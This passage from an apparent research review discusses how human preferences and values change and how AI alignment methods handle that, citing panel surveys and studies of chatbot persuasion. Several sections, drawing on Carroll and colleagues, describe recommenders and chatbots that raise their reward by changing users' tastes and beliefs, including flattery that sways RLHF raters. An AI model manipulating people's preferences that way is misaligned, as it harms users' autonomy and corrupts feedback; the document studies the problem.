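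The same problem affects the four groups in the later study. Response stability and model stability were correlated at 0.65. This may be because people who waver also change their weights, or only because inconsistent answers produce badly fitted models.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people reversed their answers. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, participants in the 2024 study chose their usual patient at least 99 percent of the time. On controversial pairs, instability was about 10 to 18 percent. The larger group had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of cases, so accidental choices were rare. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. People were most likely to reverse their answers when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal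 scores. This is a problem for elicitation, because the pairs with the least stable answers are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

### The ceiling on accuracy

People sometimes answer the same question differently, so no model can predict all their answers. The best possible model would always predict a person's usual answer, and it would be wrong whenever they gave the other one.

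For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked 10 people to judge pairs of chatbot answers and then to judge them again three days later. In 68 percent of 75 comparisons, people favored the same answer both times. Suppose that people give their usual answer with probability p on every comparison. They agree with themselves when they give the usual answer twice or the unusual answer twice:

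Retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent. A model that always predicts the usual answer would be right 80 percent of the time, and no model could do better.

The ceiling is lower if some comparisons are easy and others are toss-ups. Suppose people are certain about 36 percent of the comparisons and answer the other 64 percent at random. They would again agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but now the best possible model would also be right only 68 percent of the time. A retest agreement of 68 percent therefore puts the ceiling somewhere between 68 and 80 percent. Researchers have to present each comparison more than twice to narrow this range. The 68 percent figure is also quite uncertain because it comes from only 75 comparisons.

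People in the study were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (74 percent) than when they had called it slightly better (59 percent). The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close cases.

Because of this ceiling, a model's score can understate how often it identifies people's usual answers. Suppose people give their usual answer 80 percent of the time, and a model identifies that answer in 90 percent of comparisons. Measured against single answers, the model would score only 74 percent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Chen and colleagues correctly predicted which of two chatbot answers a person preferred only 65.8 percent of the time, and some of the error may have come from participants' inconsistency. How much depends on how often those participants would have given the same answer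 if asked again.

Retests can also help detect value change. The hospital could estimate noise by measuring how often people reverse their answers within a few days. If a model's accuracy later falls while short-term retest agreement stays the same, more noise can't be the reason, and the hospital should look for a change in values, in the situation or in who is answering.

### Preferences that form during the question

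The idea of a "usual answer" assumes that people have a preference before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They draw on two older lines of research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions again, many gave answers that had little relation to their earlier ones. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others later showed that people often construct preferences while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent death rate.

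Asking the same question again later can expose answers with no opinion behind them, and rewording it can expose preferences that people construct as they answer. Changing the order of the options can show that someone is taking the easiest answer. Genuine preferences should stay the same through all of these changes and should also predict what people do.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to existing ratings of chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and then 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as answers without an opinion and 14 as constructed preferences. However, they separated these two categories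 largely by topic, reasoning that there is nothing in a greeting to have an opinion about, so the counts partly reflect the topics of the conversations as well as what people were thinking.

A second set of ratings, in which 100 people judged how harmful various requests were, shows that noise doesn't always cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. If inconsistent people err in one direction, collecting more answers from the same mix of people won't remove the error. But the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary.

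Consistent answers also don't prove that people understood the question as intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every retest, even if the developers also meant "kind". The researchers recommend interviewing people about how they understand the question and testing statistically whether different groups interpret it differently.

### What the choices leave out

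A respondent might at first consider years of life, children and waiting time, but by the fifth session look only at years of life. They may be tired and skipping information. They may have found a shortcut that usually gives the same answer with less effort. Or they may have decided, on reflection, that having children shouldn't give anyone priority. All three explanations produce the same choices, and so the same fitted weights.

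Keswani and colleagues consider this a basic limit of learning from choices. What the hospital should do depends on why the answers changed. Giving recent answers more weight would help if the respondent had reflected, but would build fatigue into the model if they were tired. Whether the hospital should follow even a sincere change is a separate, ethical question.

Asking people for their reasons would help, especially in every session. In the kidney study, people who completed all five sessions ranked the features and described their strategy only once, at the end, so their answers can't show when or why their strategy changed. The people with the most stable answers also rated more features as important than their choices reflected. They may have simplified their decisions without noticing, or thought the other features ought to count.

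The timing of retests can help separate some explanations for changed answers. Because the repeated pairs came up twice in every session, researchers can compare reversals within a session with reversals between sessions. Pure noise would make both equally common, while a lasting shift would make reversals between sessions more common. Fatigue should build up during a session and fade after a rest, so the first few choices of the next session should resemble the ones the person made before getting tired. Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so others can try these comparisons.

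The hospital could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, if either. Someone who changed their answer after reflecting could explain why, while someone who changed it because they were tired might return to the earlier one. But people may invent a reason to seem consistent. A better test would be to wait a few days and see whether the explanation predicts their choices between new patients.

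### Lasting change over several years

Two weeks is a short time for values to change. Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly over years, give a better idea of how often they do. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analyzed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Each person answered three times, about two years apart.

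The researchers compared two accounts of what happens between interviews. In the "active updating" account, people start from their previous answer and adjust it, and the adjustment lasts:

New answer = previous answer + new influences

In the "settled dispositions" account, people have a fixed tendency, and events move them away from it only briefly:

New answer = fixed tendency + temporary influences

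Two interviews can't distinguish these accounts, since both allow the second answer to differ from the first. A third interview shows whether the change lasted. Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the other two:

Predicted third answer = constant + β × (φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If people have fixed tendencies, the first two answers predict the third equally well and φ is 0.5. If people update, the first answer adds little once the second is known, and φ moves toward 1. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

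One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey took the 18 extra people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That estimate is probably too low, because the expected 129 would also include some people whose change was lasting. For example, the total would also be 147 if 37 people changed for good and the other 220 split evenly. Even then, fewer than 2 percent of the sample would have made a lasting change, although 11 percent had changed their answer.

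Answers to 75 of the 183 questions showed no evidence of lasting change. Lasting change was clearest on topics such as gay rights, which politicians and the public were debating intensely at the time. Changes in behavior, such as going to church or joining a political party, tended to last longer than changes in private opinion, perhaps because other people and institutions help maintain them.

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley used a method that considers all three answers instead of only predicting the last one. They analyzed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of the sets, active updating fitted better in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive.

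Neither method shows how many people changed, and both can miss things. In the 2020 method, random errors in the answers push φ toward 0.5, and the constant absorbs any shift that moves everybody equally in the same direction. An AI developer would want to know about such a shift and would have to look for it in the population's average answers.

If so few people make lasting changes in two years, most reversals within two weeks are probably not changes in values. But the comparison is imperfect, because many people have thought about abortion and few have had to choose between kidney patients. Respondents may still be working out their views in the first session or two, in which case the hospital would do better to rely on later answers.

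### Personal values and age

Most questions in the General Social Survey concern particular issues or habits. Values in Schwartz's sense are more general, and psychologists expect them to be more stable. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and asked about their values seven times. They checked whether people who ranked high on a value at one time still ranked high later. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve.

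People's answers correlate at 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after 12 years. If their values changed enough each year to explain the first-year figure, the correlation after 12 years would be close to zero, so most of the first-year difference must be noise or temporary fluctuation. If all of it was, the correlation between people's underlying values over the 12 years would be about 0.83 (0.44 / 0.53), which is high but leaves room for some real change.

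Other studies give very different figures. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, which followed 270 people in their twenties, the average correlation was 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. But *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, a nine-year study of people who were about 45 at the start, found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23. The studies used different questionnaires, so a low correlation may be due more to unreliable questions than to changes in people's values.

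Another way to tell value change from noise is to look at how changes in different values relate to each other. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) found in four studies that compatible values tend to rise or fall together, while conflicting values, such as power and benevolence, move in opposite directions. Independent random errors in each answer would not produce this pattern, but a passing mood affecting several related answers might.

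Life events may affect people's values more than age does. *The structure of intraindividual value change* also reports that people who went through more life-changing events changed their values more, and that age made little difference after accounting for those events. The nine-year midlife study found no such link between events and value change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) argues that short panels have led researchers to underestimate lasting change, because longer panels increasingly show it after major life transitions.

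Few studies have followed people's values across adult life. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier ones, the 12-year Dutch study and *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), which used German surveys that lasted 18 and 26 years. In the German surveys, values kept changing until about age 40, though more slowly than in youth. As people aged, they cared more about others' welfare and about security and tradition, and less about power and success. A hospital's data will therefore probably go out of date faster if many of its respondents are young.

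### How societies change when individuals don't

In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the question was dropped from the General Social Survey. Such a large shift can be consistent with the finding that individuals rarely change their minds, because a population also changes when older people die and younger people with other views reach adulthood.

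Suppose 40 percent of the oldest adults and 70 percent of the youngest think a patient's children should count in deciding who gets a kidney. If 2 percent of adults die each year and the same number of young people replace them, support will rise by 0.6 percentage points a year, or 6 points in a decade, without anyone changing their mind.

Both processes occur, sometimes on issues that seem alike. American opinion became more favorable to gay marriage and to legal marijuana during the same years. Kiley and Vaisey found that many people had changed their minds about gay marriage, whereas the shift on marijuana came mainly from generational replacement. In the Netherlands, younger generations valued pleasure more than older ones did, but no generation's average changed over the 12 years. Leijen and colleagues found both processes for security. Younger generations valued it less, but it became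 more important to them as they aged.

The Dutch results come from the 24 percent of original respondents who answered all seven surveys. This group was older on average, and only 106 belonged to the youngest generation. Such panels lose the people whose values are most likely to change, and unless researchers add new members, they exclude anyone who reaches adulthood after the first survey. A hospital that only re-interviewed its original respondents could therefore miss a change in the population's values. Surveying a new sample each time would reveal that change but not whether individuals had changed their minds, so the hospital needs both kinds of survey.

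## Which preferences should an AI follow when they change?

Suppose the hospital has ruled out noise and found that respondents who once gave each dependent child a weight of 0.30 now give 0.70. Normally the hospital should update its software to match, but that is less clear if its own chatbot persuaded them to change their view.

The same problem can arise with a single person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to forget all that and order fast food.

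### Five candidate answers

The assistant could follow Alice's earliest preference. This makes sense when people foresee a weakness and want help resisting it, as she did. But early preferences can be the worse ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained on his preferences then would encourage those ways of thinking, even if he would soon have questioned them.

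Following current preferences respects the person who has to live with the result. A patient who used to want every possible treatment but now wants to go home should normally be able to go home. But a current preference may be as brief as a craving, and Alice may regret her order within the hour.

Final preferences have the benefit of hindsight. A student who hated practicing the piano may be glad, years later, that a teacher insisted. But an AI can also change a person's preferences so that they end up approving of what it did. If the assistant soothes Alice's worries until she eats fast food without guilt, she ends up truly satisfied, even though this outcome would have horrified her when she asked for help.

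An average counts preferences from every period of a person's life, so no single mood determines the result. But it can also produce a result the person never wanted. The hospital's respondents first favored patient A and now favor patient B, but averaging their old and new weights produces a tie, which gives the hospital no reason to choose either patient over the other.

The last candidate is what people would endorse on reflection, with accurate information. It fits the respondents who ranked patients with skin cancer in remission low without expert advice on the prognosis. Keswani and colleagues lean this way in their kidney study when they separate "legitimate" changes, which an AI should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. But nobody can observe what a person would think after ideal reflection. Someone who has joined a conspiracy movement may also reflect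 on it at length and become more convinced.

### When the AI can change the reward

Alice's case would be easier if her preferences changed on their own. To study cases where the AI may cause the change, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a series of choices. At each step, the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and the AI receives a reward as the world moves to a new state. The goal of training is to find the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. The reward function, which determines the reward at each step, normally stays fixed.

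In their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", written θ. This covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. The AI's action helps determine two things at once:

State and θ at the next step ← current state, current θ, AI's action

Reward for the step = R_θ(state, action, next state)

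The same event can now earn different rewards under different values of θ, so the instruction "maximize the total reward" is incomplete until someone specifies which θ to use. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob, who would initially score this at −100. Seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores it at +100. If the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step onward. No matter how many steps there are, Bob would want this only after being converted.

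We can't tell from the numbers which Bob is right, because the same numbers could equally describe someone who hates the first week of exercise and then comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues also show that using the same mathematics to describe a different situation can make the influence look desirable.

### A recommender that profits from changing a taste

A recommender that shows only two videos can face a choice between a user's earlier and later preferences. Suppose the user rates a documentary at 6 and an angry political clip at 3. Watching one such clip permanently changes their taste, and afterward they rate clips at 10 and documentaries at 2.

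| Videos shown | Total as the user feels at each step | Total by the original taste | Total by the taste at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, documentary | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Clip, clip | 3 + 10 = 13 | 6 | 20 |
| Documentary, clip | 6 + 3 = 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Clip, documentary | 3 + 2 = 5 | 9 | 12 |

A recommender that maximizes the user's ratings as they come in will show two clips, because it scores 13 by changing the user's taste and at most 12 by serving it. It does this even though nobody programmed it to manipulate anyone, because its actions affect the user's taste and training favors the actions that lead to higher ratings.

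Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the columns of this table. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning usually maximize clicks or other engagement, which reflects the user's tastes at each step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, which is closer to judging by the tastes they end up with. So flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can raise the score by changing the rater's mind. These matches are approximate. For instance, raters typically judge one answer at a time, which leaves little room for slow influence over many conversations.

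Developers can also train a reward model once and use it to optimize long conversations. This resembles the middle column, where the recommender sensibly shows two documentaries. But if the developers had collected the ratings after the user's taste changed, the same method would show clips forever. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, and later drifted away from those beliefs, the best policy according to the reward model would be to draw him back. Retraining might not help, because Bob would tell the developers he liked things as they were.

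### What each remedy gives up

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could maximize. Each specifies whose judgment counts, and each has a cost.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Protection from influence that raises later scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any say for the person's earlier selves |
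| Initial reward | The person at the start | Room for the person to change their mind |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Help in becoming better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Teaching, therapy and often any action at all |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Long-term planning |
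| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designers consider correct | Neutrality, since the designers must choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the AI could bring about | Most benefits, if those versions disagree |

An AI that serves only a person's initial preferences can still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial preference will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his initial preference.

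A recommender that looked only one step ahead would leave the taste of the user in the table alone, because a documentary scores 6 right away and a clip scores 3. This approach fails when influence raises reward immediately. A clickbait headline gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a shortsighted recommender will always choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But longer horizons also give influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward. If the changed user rated clips at only 7, changing their taste would produce less total reward than showing documentaries over two steps, the same over four, and more over five or longer. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could achieve without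 it, then real-time reward favors influence once the horizon is long enough.

ParetoUD is their most cautious proposal. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the qualifying policies, the AI picks one whose score under any reward function cannot be raised without lowering its score under another. Suppose that without the recommender the user would watch the newest videos, which score 4 each under both the original and changed tastes, so two total 8. Two documentaries fail because they total only 4 under the changed taste, and two clips fail because they total only 6 under the original. One of each passes, with 9 under the original taste and 12 under the changed one. But if the newest videos scored 5 each, only leaving the user alone would pass.

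Oddly, this caution rules out any action that goes against the changed taste, even if the user would never have acquired that taste without the recommender. An AI that can turn people into fanatics would need the fanatics' approval for everything it does. The test also depends on defining inaction clearly, which is hard for something like a search engine that people use all day.

All of these examples are small and invented, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences change. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems change people's preferences, and by how much.

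### How far AI systems move people

Chatbots can shift people's opinions when instructed to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with a language model for about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 percentage points (41 percent) more than a fixed message written by the model, which implies a total effect of about 10 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

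Talking to a chatbot can also change people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot was instructed to push each judgment toward the other half of a 9-point scale. Twenty-six people had some ratings pushed up and others pushed down. For acts they had rated as very immoral, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 after the conversation and to 7.0 two weeks later. For acts they had rated as mild, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts paired with a neutral conversation stayed at about 5.4.

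This result needs care because extreme ratings are partly due to chance and tend to move toward the middle on a retest, even without a chatbot. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so these shifts would largely cancel out in its average. The paper reports that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few people.

Chatbots can also shift people's opinions without being instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six language models. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. The policy group's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions about US politics and 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is ordinary response instability, but opinions shifted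 significantly more than in the travel group. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also found shifts in spoken conversations without persuasive instructions.

Only one of these recent experiments measured values in Schwartz's general sense. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After each dilemma, participants filled in a different third of a Schwartz questionnaire. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text produced by the same models.

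The conversations moved people's priorities toward personal interests and away from social ones. Compared with the readers, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a 6-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). Most of it came from higher scores for achievement and power. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference was close to zero, between −0.06 and +0.08 points. Conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

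The best evidence on longer use concerns a ranking algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to keep either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy priorities and current events than those who stayed. Twenty-five percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Party allegiance didn't change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

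Together, these studies give good evidence that AI systems shift people's opinions on particular issues, sometimes for weeks. The evidence for a lasting change in general values is much weaker. The one direct measurement found a shift after a single conversation, but it was gone by the next task. People who talk to a chatbot every day for years may respond differently, and no experiment has run that long. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes somewhat closer, with daily conversations for 28 days, and reports that people's preferences shifted even when they hadn't chosen to get support from an AI.

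### What this means for measurement

If an AI system influences its stakeholders' preferences, their later answers partly reflect that influence. A hospital that retrained its software on those answers would treat the software's influence as new evidence of what people want. The problem is worse for algorithms that give recent answers the most weight.

A comparison group can reveal an AI's effect on stakeholders' preferences. Suppose the hospital offers a chatbot that explains kidney allocation, and randomly assigns some stakeholders to go without it for a year. Support for counting a patient's children rises from 40 to 52 percent among those with the chatbot, and from 40 to 45 percent among those without it.

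Effect of the AI = (52 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 7 percentage points

The hospital can treat the 5 points as change that would have happened anyway. The other 7 points need closer examination, because the chatbot may have corrected a common mistake about who can donate, or it may have told touching stories about children and left out everyone else.

The comparison group determines what this subtraction measures. Rahman and colleagues compared conversations with reading an AI-written text, so their figures exclude any effect of the text itself. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had no group without a chatbot. Of its 83 participants, 31 percent changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot and 59 percent after talking to one that always disagreed. The difference suggests that disagreement had an effect, but some or all of the 31 percent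 could be response instability.

Taking an AI away from its users isn't a safe substitute for comparing them with people who haven't used it. When Gauthier and colleagues moved users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, the users' political attitudes didn't change significantly. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. A hospital that switched its chatbot off for a few weeks and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had never had any influence. The hospital needs a comparison group that hasn't yet used the chatbot, but such people will become harder to find. They may also hear the chatbot's arguments from friends who use it, which would make the measured effect too small.

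### Who decides which change is legitimate?

A comparison group shows how much an AI changed people's answers, but not whether the change was acceptable. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts, argues that AI systems have a duty not to cause illegitimate changes in people's values and a duty not to prevent legitimate ones. A recommender that changes tastes for profit can violate the first duty, and a system locked to old preferences can violate the second.

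One possible test is whether people could notice what was happening and stop it. The persuasive chatbot in the study of moral judgments would probably fail. Participants found it about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, which the researchers took as a sign that participants didn't know its purpose. But self-determination doesn't settle every case. Alice freely asked her assistant to overrule her later requests and then freely made one, so the assistant has to override one of her choices whatever it does.

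Hewitt and colleagues propose judging a change in preferences by its process instead of its outcome, with deliberative polls as the standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree with each other. The organizers measure opinions before and after. People who disagree about tax policy might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

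The researchers compared their chatbot conversations with four earlier polls on the same 65 proposals. Opinions tended to shift in similar directions in both, but the travel group showed no such pattern. However, the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on average, while the conversations left it about the same (+0.03). One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that chatbots tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents do.

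This standard has limits, several of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody still has to choose the experts and write the balanced material. The ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. An AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does and lose points for disagreeing with it. The reverse problem seems more serious to a hospital, because a chatbot could frighten people into moving in the same direction as a poll, and the comparison would not reveal this.

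### Governing how preferences develop

If AI systems are going to influence people anyway, developers could set limits on that influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose this as the main task of alignment. They describe preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to general values. An AI should try to improve people's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

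- Its actions should not create too much conflict between the layers, such as between a person's wants and values.
- The person should not, looking back at the end, regret the course of events too much.
- The AI's total influence on preferences should stay within a budget.
- Factual errors that affect preferences should not grow on average.
- When the AI is unsure what a person wants, it should keep their options open.

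Developers apply the budget by comparing people's average preferences with what those preferences would have been under a baseline, such as a human adviser or no AI. Suppose the hospital tracks the weight respondents give to each child.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | |
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

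With a budget of 0.30, this chatbot would not be acceptable. The rise from 0.30 to 0.40 doesn't count against it, because that would have happened anyway. The proposal also caps the difference at any one time. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, whereas this proposal allows a tutor or therapist to change people to some degree.

If a hospital applies the formula to a whole population, it can miss a chatbot's influence because the formula compares averages. A chatbot that raised the weight for half of its users and lowered it by the same amount for the other half would appear to have no influence. The constraint on regret is also weak on its own, because it relies on the person's preferences at the end, and successful manipulation leaves people without regrets. The budget therefore has to prevent manipulation, and whether it does depends on the choice of baseline.

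Critics could fairly call this approach paternalistic, because someone has to decide how much change is too much, which beliefs are errors, and whether a person's long-term goals outrank their immediate wants. Kanwal and Tran go further in cases such as addiction or discrimination, where they think an AI may need to intervene because the baseline itself is harmful. A company could use the same reasoning to justify steering its customers toward whatever it considers good for them. But refusing to set limits is also a choice, since the AI will influence people regardless. Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as one possible set and admit that any such set rests on judgments about which changes are improvements. They have not built or tested a system that follows these constraints, and such a system would have to infer preferences that nobody can observe directly.

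### Fairness over time

Stakeholders also conflict with each other, and a single decision often cannot satisfy everyone. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) suggest judging a series of decisions as a whole, so that an AI can favor different stakeholders at different times. They call this temporal pluralism.

The method has three parts. One function tracks how well each stakeholder has fared so far, a filter picks when to check, and another function combines the results into a score. In the paper's example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. It tracks how often each friend has had their preferred food, checks after every ten dinners, and multiplies all the numbers. Multiplication rewards balance, because a single zero makes the whole score zero.

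With two friends, one of whom likes Thai food and the other Italian, it works as follows.

| Plan for 20 dinners | Preferred dinners after 10 | Preferred dinners after 20 | Score if checked only at the end | Score if checked after 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Ten Thai, then ten Italian | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 100 | 0 |

Checking only at the end makes the plans look equally fair, even though one friend waited through ten dinners for a turn. Checking after every dinner would be too strict, because somebody always has zero after the first one, so every plan would score zero. Whoever chooses when to check therefore strongly influences what counts as fair, and Klassen and colleagues leave open which schedule and formula are best. They suggest studying how people already share things over time, such as by taking turns and queuing.

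Turn-taking works for dinners because a friend who loses today can win next week, but a patient who doesn't get a kidney may not live until the next one. In a hospital, turn-taking makes more sense for groups, such as regions or blood types, than for individuals. It could keep one region from losing every close decision, but that would be no comfort to the patients who lost. Taking turns also means treating every preference as deserving a turn, including a stakeholder's wish to exclude patients of another religion.

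The method doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences either. An assistant could raise its score by persuading all five friends to like Thai food, and Klassen and colleagues warn that less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy. If one friend stops liking Italian food halfway through, someone must also decide whether the earlier Italian dinners still count as that friend's turns.

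## How can a trained model be updated as values shift?

Suppose the hospital has decided that people really do care more about dependent children than they used to, and that its software should reflect this. If the software is a formula with a few weights, the hospital can run a new survey and replace them. A chatbot is harder to update because its learned preferences are spread over billions of numbers, and collecting a full new set of comparisons and training again is expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reuse most of the earlier data and training.

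### Giving recent answers more weight

The simplest method keeps the old answers but gives recent ones more weight. Suppose the hospital has asked the same number of people each year for ten years to choose between patients A and B. In the first eight years 60 percent chose A, and in the last two years 40 percent did. If the hospital weights all the answers equally, its model predicts that 56 percent will choose A now.

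A sliding window uses only the answers from the last few years. Discounting keeps every answer but multiplies its weight by a fixed factor for each year of age. With a factor of 0.7, the newest answers have a weight of 1, those a year older 0.7, and those two years older 0.49.

| Weighting | Share of weight on the last two years | Predicted chance of choosing A | Equivalent years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
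| All ten years equally | 20% | 56% | 10 |
| Window of five years | 40% | 52% | 5 |
| Discount factor of 0.7 | 52% | 50% | 5.4 |
| Window of two years | 100% | 40% | 2 |

The last column gives the number of equally weighted years that would produce an equally precise estimate. Discounting comes slightly closer to current opinion than the five-year window and is about as precise. The two-year window is exactly right, but only because it happens to start when opinion changed, and it leaves the hospital with a fifth of its data.

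Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, brought discounting to language models. They started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more probable the model in training makes it than the starting model did:

Score = τ × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

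The constant τ controls how closely the new model has to stay to the starting one. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and uses the same penalty as a reward model. Non-Stationary DPO, first released in 2024, multiplies each penalty by a discount:

Loss = sum over all comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P(chosen answer over rejected answer))

Here T is the current time step, t is the step at which the person made the comparison, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest step have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, which the researchers used in several tests, a comparison loses half its weight about every 13.5 steps, and 100 steps of data weigh about as much as 20 steps of new data. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

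The best γ depends on how fast preferences move. Son and colleagues derive a formula for it, but to use it a developer would have to guess an upper limit on the total drift. They also prove an upper bound on the method's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas the usual bound for methods that can assume stable preferences shrinks with the square root. By these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as much data when preferences drift and four times as much when they don't.

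### How well discounting has worked

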